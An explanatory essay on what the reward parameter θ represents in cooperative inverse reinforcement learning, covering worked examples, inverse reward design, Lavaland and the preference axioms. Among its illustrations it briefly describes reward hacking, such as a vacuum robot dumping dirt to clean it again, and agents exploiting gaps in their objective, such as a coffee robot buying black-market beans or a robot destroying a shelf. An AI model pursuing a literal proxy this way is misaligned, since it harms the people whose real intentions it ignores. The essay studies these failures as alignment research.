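# What the reward parameter stands for in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

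## The game and the place of the parameter in it

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards a shared goal that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a game for two players, a "human" and a "robot", who receive the same reward. The human knows which outcomes bring reward, and the robot has to infer this from what she does. The reward parameter, written θ (theta), represents everything the robot is missing, and its value determines the reward for every outcome in the game.

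The game formalizes what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue the objective people really have when they are prone to misstate it. They take an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell, who is one of them, and Peter Norvig. A designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot earns the most by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up. In CIRL, the robot starts with a set of possible objectives, rather than a finished one, and revises their probabilities as it watches the human, so it will end up serving whatever θ stands for. That could be the behaviour a designer has in mind, a person's preferences, or her welfare. These can differ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not settle which of them θ stands for.

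### Rewards, planning, and planning in reverse

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state of the world, and the agent aims to make the total over all steps as large as possible. Researchers in artificial intelligence use reward functions because stating a goal is usually easier than writing out the behaviour that reaches it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to using a compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run. The designer writes a short statement of what counts as success, and an optimisation algorithm turns it into behaviour.

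The standard model of planning with a reward function is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest value.

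Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximises. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) credits the idea to a 1998 paper by Russell. The basic version assumes that the person acts optimally, but even then many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and a function that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour. Bayesian versions therefore keep a probability distribution over reward functions and update it with each action they observe. They also tend to relax the assumption that the person acts optimally. In the common form that Hadfield-Menell uses, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β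 grows the person's behaviour approaches the optimal policy. Hadfield-Menell points out that one can learn how the physical world works from enough data, but cannot learn a person's goal from any amount of data without assuming something about how goals produce behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in trying to solve the alignment problem with IRL, where a robot watches people, learns their reward function and acts on it. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning may learn a reward function in which coffee ranks high, and then seek coffee for itself instead of getting it for the person. They fix this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward. The second, deeper flaw is that IRL treats the person as if she acted alone, with the robot as a passive observer. But someone who expects help with the coffee tomorrow has reason to explain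 the steps today, or to show where the spare coffee is, and the robot has reason to ask what a button does. The model needs two players to represent these interactions.

### The definition

A CIRL game is a tuple, M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, with these elements:

- S is the set of world states, which both players can see.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T is the transition distribution. It gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
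- Θ is the parameter space, the set of possible values of θ.
- R is the reward function. It takes a state, an action by each player and a value of θ, and returns a real number, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).
- P₀ is a probability distribution over starting points, where a starting point is a pair: an initial state s₀ and a value of θ.
- γ is the discount factor.

Play begins with a random draw from P₀, which sets the initial state and θ together. The human observes θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Both receive the reward R and see each other's action. T then produces the next state.

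θ is drawn once, before anyone acts, and both players know the distribution it is drawn from. The robot therefore starts with an accurate prior. It does not know which θ this human has, but it knows the probability of each value.

Only the human observes θ, and she knows it exactly from the start, without having to experiment or reflect. The robot cannot infer θ from its own payoffs, because the definition gives its policy only past states and actions as input, not rewards. The human's actions are therefore the robot's only evidence about θ, apart from anything the initial state reveals.

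Neither player's actions can change θ, and it does not change over time, because the transition distribution covers only the world state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call θ "static" to distinguish it from the changing world state.

Finally, θ sets the reward of both players, so the robot has no separate payoff that could conflict with the human's. Both gain if the robot understands what the human wants. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the objective doesn't explicitly include either.

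A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player. The best pair has the highest expected reward when the players can agree on a plan before the human sees θ. A pair is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Because θ is the only private information in the game, finding the best pair reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP).

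In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest base case of assistance games, the wider class of models in which a machine acts for a person whose goal it must learn.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with an office that needs paperclips and staples. The human goes first and makes two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. With paperclips written first, these options are (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0). The robot watches her turn and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips, written (0,90), (50,50) and (90,0). If it specialises, it makes ten fewer items in total. The game ends after the robot's turn, so nobody can correct it.

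The parameter θ is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely at the start. When a player makes p paperclips and q staples, the reward is

R = θp + (1−θ)q.

At θ = 1 only paperclips count, at θ = 0 only staples do, and at θ = 0.5 they count the same.

On its turn, the robot will learn nothing more about θ, so it should pick the output with the highest expected reward. Since R is linear in θ, the expected reward is the reward at the mean of the robot's belief. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that knows this and sees two staples will have a belief spread evenly from 0 to 1/3, so it should act as if θ were 1/6. In general, making 50 of each is best when the mean lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and outside that range the robot should make only one of the two products.

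Suppose the human ignores the robot and maximises the reward from her own two items. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "demonstration by expert", and standard IRL assumes it. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If she makes two staples, a robot that expects this rule concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. The expected reward is then 67.5 for 90 staples and 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes 90 staples.

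For a human with θ = 0.1 this works well. For a human with θ = 0.49 it does not, because she is close to indifferent and would much rather have 100 mixed items than 90 staples. These are her three options, given how the robot will respond:

| Human makes | Reward at θ = 0.49 | Robot then makes | Reward at θ = 0.49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 1.02 | (0,90) | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| (1,1) | 1.00 | (50,50) | 50.00 | 51.00 |
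| (2,0) | 0.98 | (90,0) | 44.10 | 45.08 |

Two staples look best in isolation, by 0.02. One of each costs her that 0.02 and brings in another 4.10 on the robot's turn.

For any θ, a human who foresees the robot's response is in effect choosing between 92 staples, worth 92(1−θ); 51 of each, worth 51; and 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. Making one of each is at least as good as making two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1−θ), or θ ≥ 41/92. It is at least as good as making two paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, or θ ≤ 51/92. So she makes one of each whenever θ is in [41/92, 51/92], roughly 0.446 to 0.554.

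The robot has no reason to change its responses now that she has changed her rule, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. When it sees one of each, its belief is uniform over the interval, with a mean of 0.5, and the mixed batch is worth 50 against 45 for either specialised batch. When it sees two staples, its belief runs from 0 to 41/92, and 90 staples are worth about 70 against 50 for the mixed batch. The case of two paperclips is symmetric. The expert demonstration is not part of any equilibrium with the robot that learns from it, because the human does better by choosing differently.

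Choosing demonstrations to teach matters a good deal for the human at 0.49, but averaged over the whole prior it raises the expected total only from 69 to about 69.27, because most values of θ are far enough from the middle that plain demonstration already leads the robot to the right batch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found much larger differences in a simulated navigation task, in which a robot watches a path across a grid and then has to steer for itself. They measured regret, the reward lost in comparison with a robot that knows θ. Demonstrations chosen to teach reduced regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three features in the reward function, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. An algorithm played the human in both conditions, so the figures show how much skilled teaching would help, but not whether people teach that way. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of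 the field, gives a reason to doubt that they do. Doing a task nearly as well as one can may be easier for a person than teaching it optimally, because the teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. In the office, she would have to know that the robot takes two staples to mean "anything below a half".

### What the mathematics leaves open

A value of θ is a label that picks out one reward function from a set, and the label can be almost anything. If one replaced θ everywhere with 1−θ, or with a serial number for each possible human, and adjusted R and P₀ to match, every payoff and equilibrium in these calculations would stay the same. In the office, θ is a single number. In the navigation task, it is a list of three or ten weights, which the experimenters drew at random 500 times, so there θ did not describe anyone's wishes. In an earlier model by Fern and others, an assistant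 does not know which goal a person is heading for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this model as a special case of CIRL where θ encodes a goal state. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell calls θ the human's "type", the general term in game theory for what one player privately knows.

The mathematics does limit what θ can stand for. In the office example, θ = 0.49 sets a fixed exchange rate: 51 paperclips are worth exactly as much as 49 staples, however many of either the human already owns. The world state includes her stock, but the reward function doesn't use it. This is specific to the example, and a different R could make the rate depend on her stock.

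The game also requires rewards under different values of θ to be on a common scale, because the robot averages over those values. Suppose the robot thinks that θ is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. The mean is 0.5, so it makes 50 of each. Now multiply all rewards under θ = 0.4 by ten. A human with θ = 0.4 still ranks every outcome as she did before, but the robot's best choice changes to 90 staples, with an expected reward of 288 against 275 for the mixed batch. The robot therefore needs to know both the ranking of outcomes under each θ and how much is at stake under one value compared with another.

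The rest of θ's meaning has to be inferred from the words around the formulas, and these vary. Directly after the definition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that θ "represents the human's internal reward function", as though it were something already inside her. In the office example, it describes her "preference for paperclips vs staples". But the definition introduces the player as a "human or principal". In economics, a principal is the party an agent acts for, and the paper's illustration is an employer who sets incentives so that employees maximise her profit, which is not a state of her mind. Elsewhere they write of "the correct reward function", which implies that a reward function can be incorrect, and their abstract describes the robot's task as contributing to "maximization of value for the humans".

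Later descriptions of θ also vary. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), on solving larger CIRL games faster, defines θ only as the parameters of the reward function. But its stated aim is to create systems that act on the objectives of their "human user", who need not be the person who designed or bought the machine. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said that how realistic the model is depends on what one imagines θ to capture.

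For the human in the office, θ = 0.49, and one of each is worth 51 while two staples are worth 46.92, whatever θ stands for. It may be an instruction about output, meaning that whoever is in charge of the robot intends it to count a staple as 0.51 and a paperclip as 0.49 when it decides what to make. It may be a trade-off, meaning that the human would, all things considered, be equally satisfied with 51 paperclips or 49 staples. Or it may be a weighting of what is good for her, meaning that a staple improves her life slightly more than a paperclip does, whether or not she would choose the staple.

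## The parameter as the behaviour a designer intends

On one reading, θ stands for what a robot's designer intends it to do. It picks out the reward function that correctly expresses her goal in every situation the robot could reach. This function can differ from the one she writes down, because people leave things out, and it can differ from her own tastes. In the office, she may have chosen θ = 0.49 because of what customers pay for paperclips and staples, even though she has no use for either.

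Hadfield-Menell described θ in similar terms in a 2019 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. He called it "an encoding of what you would like the system to do" and said that it isn't really what people usually mean by preferences. He hedged the remark with "in some sense", and elsewhere in the interview he spoke of the human's preferences and compared θ to welfare, so this is hardly an official definition. But it fits his account of what CIRL is for.

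That account starts from how people build AI systems in practice. A designer writes down an objective, picks an optimisation algorithm and looks at the resulting behaviour. She then changes the objective or the algorithm and runs it again until she gets what she wanted. Researchers tend to count only the optimisation as the AI and to leave the designer out of their models. CIRL includes her as a player in the game, and her moves are whatever she does to convey the goal, such as writing a reward function, demonstrating the task, or saying which of two outcomes is better.

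A robot can correct a mistaken model of physics from what it observes, but not a mistaken objective, because what it is supposed to do is, as he put it in the same interview, "arbitrary". This makes sense on the designer reading, where the designer's intentions determine what the robot is for, so she has to supply the objective.

### The goal behind the instructions

In his 2021 dissertation, Hadfield-Menell frames the alignment problem in terms of the gap between instructions and intentions. Designers give their systems incomplete or incorrect incentives, and he proposes systems that respond to uncertainty about the principal's "true, unobserved, intended goal". When he explains why the gap is harmful, he identifies the principal as the designer, although his final chapter also discusses users.

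Economists study principal–agent problems in which the agent has interests of its own, such as an employee who might prefer an easy day to a productive one. A robot has no such interests and starts out, as Hadfield-Menell puts it, as much more of a blank slate. Any conflict between a robot and its designer therefore comes from the difference between what the designer wrote and what she meant. Hadfield-Menell compares this to what the management scholar Steven Kerr called the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. For example, universities reward students for grades in the hope that they will learn, and this leads to organised cheating.

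He also proves that the gap can do the principal great harm. Suppose the principal cares about several attributes of the world, each of which adds less value the more of it there is, and all of which draw on the same resources. If the written objective omits any of them, a robot that keeps optimising it will eventually drive the omitted ones as low as they can go. His example is a coffee robot whose objective omits the law and the environment. To free up money for better brewing equipment, it buys beans from black-market producers who use destructive farming methods. The owner gets slightly better coffee, but she would never have agreed to get it this way.

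### Small tasks and large ones

The intended goal can be modest. One of Hadfield-Menell's examples is a cooking game in which θ is a recipe. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). Each player can prepare one unit of an ingredient per turn, and they get a reward of 1 if they complete the right recipe and 0 otherwise. In the best solution, a human who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, because the robot can safely prepare bread or meat in either case. If she starts with bread, the robot can therefore infer that she wants a sandwich. θ doesn't include whether she is hungry or whether soup would be good for her.

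Laidlaw and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Here θ is a structure that a person wants to build in Minecraft, the block-building video game. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many for a robot to list each with its probability. They extended AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards, so that the assistant can plan without knowing the goal. The assistant did better than ones trained by imitation learning or by reinforcement learning without planning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This is good evidence that assistance games can work at scale when θ is a task with a definite end state, but weaker evidence that they can when the goal is something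 nobody could draw up as a blueprint.

Even a simple task can involve both a goal and a manner of reaching it. *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024) calls the goal an intention and the manner a preference. A person and a robot arm move an object, such as a clothes hanger or a wheel, between support points. The robot keeps a probability for each destination on a list and learns a reward function for the path the person likes to take there. Unlike in CIRL, the robot also has a separate reward function. In a CIRL model of the same task, θ would have to cover both the destination and the path. This is compatible with the designer reading, since someone who builds a robot to work alongside people presumably intends it to move things the way they like.

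How much θ has to cover depends on what the robot can do. If a system designs computer processors and can only output a circuit layout, a θ that weighs speed, heat and cost may be enough. If the same system can also spend money, hire contractors and write to suppliers, its designer will have many more intentions for it, such as that it not defraud anyone. The formulas stay the same, but the robot's set of actions, the environment those actions affect and the prior all change, and the prior now has to cover much richer goals. For a robot with enough power over the world, the intended behaviour would depend on nearly everything the designer cares about.

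### Inverse reward design

If θ is what the designer meant, the reward function she writes is evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and others developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), and Hadfield-Menell also sets out the method in his dissertation. He told AXRP that he regards inverse reward design as an assistance game in which the human's only action is to write down a proxy reward.

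A written reward has a practical advantage over a demonstration. Nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by controlling each motor directly, and if the robot assumes the demonstrator is competent, a clumsy attempt may not fit any θ. But every proxy reward a designer writes specifies some behaviour that the robot can carry out and learn from.

The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps a robot takes on grass. The true weights, w*, play the role of θ. The designer writes proxy weights w̃ with a particular training environment in mind. A robot that optimises w̃ there will behave in some way, and φ̃ is the list of average feature totals that this behaviour produces. The central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

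P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here w*·φ̃ is the true reward for what the robot does when it follows the proxy, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief about the true weights after reading the proxy is

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

where Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies that the designer could have written. Without Z, the robot would favour reward functions that give high scores to everything, whatever she wrote.

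Suppose the office designer writes the proxy 0.49 for a robot that can make 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips. Optimising this proxy produces the mixed batch. Let the true θ be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, with equal probability, and let β be 0.2. To keep Z short, assume she chose from three proxies, one leading to each batch. The mixed batch is worth 50 under every θ. At θ = 0.5 the other two batches are worth 45 each, so the probability that she picks the proxy for the mixed batch is e¹⁰/(e⁹ + e¹⁰ + e⁹), or about 0.58. At θ = 0.3 the 90 staples are worth 63, and the probability falls to about 0.07. By symmetry, it is the same at θ = 0.7. After reading the proxy, the robot assigns a probability of about 81% to θ = 0.5 and just under 10% to each of the other values.

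Computing Z is hard in larger problems because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every proxy in the sum. Hadfield-Menell offers two approximations. The robot can sum over a random sample of proxies or over possible behaviours. The second option amounts to running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given β demonstrations with the feature totals φ̃. β is higher when the robot assumes she is better at writing rewards.

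The robot now moves to an office with a metal shelf, which it can cut up for wire. With the extra wire it can make 60 of each item instead of 50. The designer's proxy doesn't include shelves, so a robot that takes it literally cuts up the shelf to make more items. Suppose the true reward for destroying the shelf is −100, 0 or +100, and that these are equally likely at the start. The training office had no shelf, so the proxy would have led to the same behaviour there whichever value was true, and the robot still assigns each a probability of one third.

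This uncertainty does not by itself protect the shelf. The −100 and the +100 cancel out, so the expected reward for cutting it up is still 60, compared with 50 for leaving it alone. A CIRL robot maximises expected reward, so it cuts up the shelf. Hadfield-Menell therefore adds a cautious planner, which draws a sample of weights from the robot's belief and picks the plan whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. Cutting up the shelf could bring −40, so the robot now leaves it alone. A prior under which destruction is bad on average could also have saved the shelf, but either way the protection comes from something other than the designer's instructions.

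Adding a constant to every reward under one set of weights does not change the choices of a robot that maximises its average reward over the possible weights, but it can change which case is the worst for a robot that plans for the worst case. The second robot therefore has to measure all the reward functions from a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell suggests, among other options, setting the value of the initial state to zero under all of them. When the robot is very unsure, it then tends to stay where it is.

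He tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with four kinds of terrain. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass where possible and avoid lava, but the training map contains only dirt, grass and the target. On a new map with lava, a robot that follows the proxy as written goes through the lava, while the inverse reward design robot goes around it. In a second test, two sensors give matching readings during training, but in some cells of the new map one detects the target and the other detects grass. The robot that follows the proxy as written heads for these cells because the proxy refers to only one of the sensors. The inverse reward design robot goes where both sensors detect the target. In the hardest version, the designer never builds a lava detector, and the inverse reward design robot still avoids the lava using only raw, noisy readings that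 differ by terrain.

Lava really is harmful in these small simulated worlds, but the robot would have been just as careful to avoid an unfamiliar shortcut that the designer would have liked. It has learned only that the reward function she wrote doesn't settle whether she wants it to keep out of the lava.

### Cases the designer never considered

Lavaland also raises a problem for the designer reading. The equations include a true weight for lava from the start, but if the designer pictured only grass, dirt and a target, she may not have intended anything about lava.

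Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would specify what happens in every possible situation, but real contracts never do. Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the comparison with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, lists several reasons. The parties fail to foresee a case, decide that drafting a clause for it costs more than it is worth, or realise that no court could check whether the clause's condition was met. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more, or want a third party with better information to decide.

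His counterpart to renegotiation is to let the designer write a new proxy for each new environment, and the robot treats all the proxies as evidence about the same θ. In a study with human participants, he found that this reduced the mental effort of writing rewards and that the results carried over well to new situations. But he concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the designer in his model has a complete specification that works in every environment but fails to write it down. People who renegotiate a contract may be deciding something for the first time.

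A defender of this reading can reply that people can intend something without having thought of it. Someone who sends a robot to fetch a parcel intends the parcel to arrive unburnt, even if she never thought about fire. Human agents routinely fill such gaps, and contracts depend on this, since courts and customs supply many of the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell wants AI systems to be similarly sensitive to outside norms.

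This seems right for lava, but it is not obvious how to fill some other gaps. In the office, θ = 0.49 sets the same exchange rate for the first hundred items as for the millionth, but the designer chose it with batches of about a hundred in mind. Asked about a machine that can make a million, she might say that it should stop long before then, or that paperclips keep better than staples, and her answer might depend on the wording of the question. R still has to return a number for this case, and it is hard to see how that number could represent an intention she already had. If custom fills the gap, θ will contain what other people take her to have meant, which is not the same as her intention. The reading works best for a robot that stays close to the situations its designer had in mind.

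### The same behaviour from different rewards

Although this reading is about intended behaviour, θ can't simply be a description of behaviour. A reward function that heavily penalises lava and one that rewards it produce the same path on the Lavaland training map. Two designers could therefore both be satisfied with the robot's behaviour in training but want opposite behaviour on the next map.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell discusses replacing a chess program with a table that lists a precomputed move for each position. He asks what it would mean for such a table to share its owner's values, and doesn't think the mathematics gives a clear answer. If a rule of chess changed, a program that searches for checkmate could adapt but the table could not, so the table leaves out something that a designer who wants to win intends.

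Some differences between reward functions never matter, however. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which ones in a 1999 paper on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a system learn. Take any bounded function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add the following bonus whenever the system moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses are [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't change which one is best. This holds whatever the transition rule is, so two reward functions that differ only by such a bonus will have the same optimal policies in new environments too. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that for any other form of bonus, there is some environment and original reward for which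 adding the bonus makes the wrong behaviour optimal.

The vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning can earn more by dumping dirt and cleaning it up again. If its designer instead sets Φ to minus the amount of dirt on the floor and gives the robot only the bonus above, the robot loses as much by dumping dirt as it gained by cleaning it up, after discounting. Repeating the cycle then earns exactly as much as standing next to the dirt and doing nothing.

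A designer therefore doesn't have to intend one exact reward function. If several differ only by bonuses of this form, a robot that maximises expected reward will serve her equally well with any of them. (For a worst-case planner the constant −Φ(s₀) does matter, which is again the problem of the common reference point.) But changing the weight on lava is not equivalent to adding such a bonus. θ has to specify this weight, and the behaviour she intends on the training map doesn't determine it. So θ is better understood as the standard by which she would judge the robot's behaviour in any environment, including those where she has never applied it.

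A human can sometimes convey this standard through behaviour that is informative only because of a convention shared with the robot. Hadfield-Menell constructs a game with two equally likely values of θ, which assign the same rewards to grass, dirt and the target but exactly opposite rewards to lava. The training map has no lava and more than one best path. Afterwards, the robot must choose between a map with lava and one without. If the human picks among the best paths at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. But if both players treat one path as meaning "lava is good" and another as meaning "lava is bad", the robot will always choose correctly. Both pairs of strategies are equilibria, and the second earns more reward. The opposite convention would work equally well, but if the human uses one and the robot the other, the robot will be wrong every time.

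### Designers and users

CIRL has a single human, but most software has at least a designer and a user. Suppose the manufacturer's designer intends the office robot to use θ = 0.49, while the employee who uses it has θ = 0.1. The employee makes two staples. A robot that treats this as an expert demonstration will make 90 staples, which are worth 81 by the employee's weights and 45.9 by the designer's. The mixed batch would have been worth 50 by either. On the designer reading, the robot has made a mistake, because it treated the employee's staples as evidence of the designer's intentions. This is awkward for the designer reading, since the user is normally the person a robot observes.

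The natural answer is that designers usually intend their products to serve the user. The designer's goal is then for the robot to do what this employee wants, so the two staples count as evidence after all. But then the user supplies all the content of θ, and it is again unclear whether θ stands for what she intends, what she prefers or what is good for her.

A designer may not intend what is good for the user. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell imagines assistance games helping a designer at Facebook to specify which kinds of content the company wants to recommend. That would improve on maximising clicks, which he blames for promoting addictive and extremist material, but the goal would still be the company's. In the dissertation he adds that even if engineers could define good engagement, someone would have to get companies to adopt the definition, and that it is an ethical question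 who should provide it. If a company wants its users hooked and its system hooks them, then on a strict designer reading the system has served θ perfectly. One can accept this and say that alignment is always with somebody, and that the company's aims are a matter for regulators. On that view, a robot can solve the CIRL game and still harm the person using it.

Well-meaning designers can also build robots that fail their users. In another of Hadfield-Menell's examples, a coffee robot learns from its owner's daily choices and corrects what look like slips, since she orders before she is fully awake. She usually likes rich drinks but sometimes picks a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot's model doesn't include the budget, so the robot treats the light drinks as mistakes and ends up making only rich ones. θ was supposed to describe the user, but no value in the parameter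 space the designer had chosen fitted her.

Researchers have also begun to study games with several principals, where each person has a reason to mislead the robot because it must weigh their goals against each other. Suppose two colleagues have θ = 0.45 and θ = 0.25, and the robot maximises the sum of their rewards and treats each person's two items as an expert demonstration. If both make two staples, the robot makes 90 staples. The first colleague then gets a total of 50.60, with 1.10 from her own items and 49.50 from the robot's. If she pretends to prefer paperclips and makes two of them, the robot takes the average θ to be 0.5 and makes the mixed batch. Her total is then 50.90, with 0.90 from her own items and 50.00 from the robot's. Her lie gains her 0.30 and reduces what her colleague gets from the robot's batch from 67.50 to 50.

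If each of them had made 20 items instead of two, lying would have lost her 2.00 from her own output and gained her only 0.50 from the robot, so she would have done better by being honest. Fickinger and colleagues (2020) found a general result of this kind in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. As Hadfield-Menell summarises it, when people earn a large enough share of their reward directly from their own actions, the game avoids several of the negative results of voting theory. This condition becomes harder to meet as robots do more of the work.

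## The parameter as preferences in economics and philosophy

If a robot is meant to serve whoever uses it, θ has to describe that person, and it is usually taken to represent her preferences. In the office example, θ = 0.49 then describes the trade-off she herself would make between paperclips and staples. Economists and philosophers have given "preference" fairly exact meanings, which determine what sort of person θ can describe.

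### Rankings and utilities

In economics, a preference is a comparison between two options. Someone weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, if she ranks A at least as high as B. If she also ranks B at least as high as A, she is indifferent, written A ~ B. Economists usually assume that her ranking is complete, meaning that for any two options she ranks one at least as high as the other, and transitive, meaning that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

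A utility function represents such a ranking by assigning higher numbers to preferred options. The human with θ = 0.49 ranks the mixed batch (worth 50) above 90 staples (45.9), and 90 staples above 90 paperclips (44.1). The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would represent this ranking just as well. But a robot that averages over possibilities needs the sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order.

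John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that one can recover the distances from how a person ranks gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four axioms this takes:

- Completeness: she can compare any two gambles, if only by being indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: her ranking of gambles contains no cycles.
- Independence: she weakly prefers A to B exactly when she weakly prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
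- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

Her ranking of gambles satisfies these axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks all gambles the same way. In the office example, continuity means that she likes some gamble between the mixed batch and 90 paperclips exactly as much as 90 staples. If p is the probability of the mixed batch, solving 50p + 44.1(1−p) = 45.9 gives p ≈ 0.305. Doubling every reward or adding ten to each leaves this probability unchanged. Replacing the rewards with 3, 2 and 1 preserves their order but changes the probability to 0.5, so those numbers misdescribe her attitude to gambles.

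The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. They treat rewards as notation that gets its meaning from the preference ordering it refers to. This is why requiring a common scale across values of θ is awkward for this reading. Multiplying every reward under θ = 0.4 by ten changed the robot's choice without changing anything the human prefers. For the robot's final choice, the multiplication has the same effect as making that θ ten times as likely relative to the others. The robot can't learn the right scale from the human's preferences, so someone other than her has to choose it.

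### Choices, judgements and whole futures

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists derive the ranking from what people buy. If someone buys a box of staples when she could have afforded a box of paperclips, she reveals a preference for the staples. To be consistent, she should not buy the paperclips on another day when she could have afforded the staples. This approach, called revealed preference, lets economists work without knowing what anyone is thinking.

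Inverse reinforcement learning also infers preferences from choices. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell described it as a bias in modelling behaviour. The robot assumes that the person is satisfying a set of preferences, which shapes its predictions of what she will do in new environments. On that description, θ could be a device for predicting her behaviour and need not correspond to anything in her mind.

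In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences are total comparative evaluations, meaning that they rank a person's options in light of everything that matters to her, including her moral duties. He rejects equating preference with choice, because choices also depend on beliefs. If she picks up a box labelled "paperclips" and it turns out to hold staples, her choice doesn't show that she prefers staples. On Hausman's account, θ = 0.49 already reflects everything she weighs, such as the cost of wire or a promise to a colleague, so no other consideration could override it.

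Stuart Russell uses "preferences" in a similarly inclusive sense in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in full detail, and then saying which is better. These options are much larger than batches of stationery, and someone who wants 50 of each item this afternoon may still prefer a future in which the office has gone paperless and needs neither.

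### What a reward function adds

A utility function can assign any number to a whole future. The reward function in CIRL is more restricted because it assigns a number to each step, and the value of a future is the discounted sum of those numbers. θ can therefore represent the human's ranking of futures only if a discounted sum of per-step rewards can produce that ranking.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues worked out which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They take a goal to be a person's ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles over histories. One policy counts as better than another if, from some point on, the person always prefers the histories it produces.

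The four axioms almost suffice. One can define the reward for each step as the amount of utility that it adds to the history so far. But this reward depends on the entire past, and computing it may take a perfect memory. To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Take two histories A and B and put the same step t in front of both. Her preference between the lengthened histories must then be γ(t) times as strong as her preference between A and B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. (Gambles give "as strong" a meaning: she prefers A to B as strongly as C to D if she is indifferent between a coin flip for A or D and a coin flip for B or C.) All five axioms hold if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

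u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history h with t put in front, and the expected value of u ranks gambles as she does. CIRL asks for slightly more, since its γ is the same at every step.
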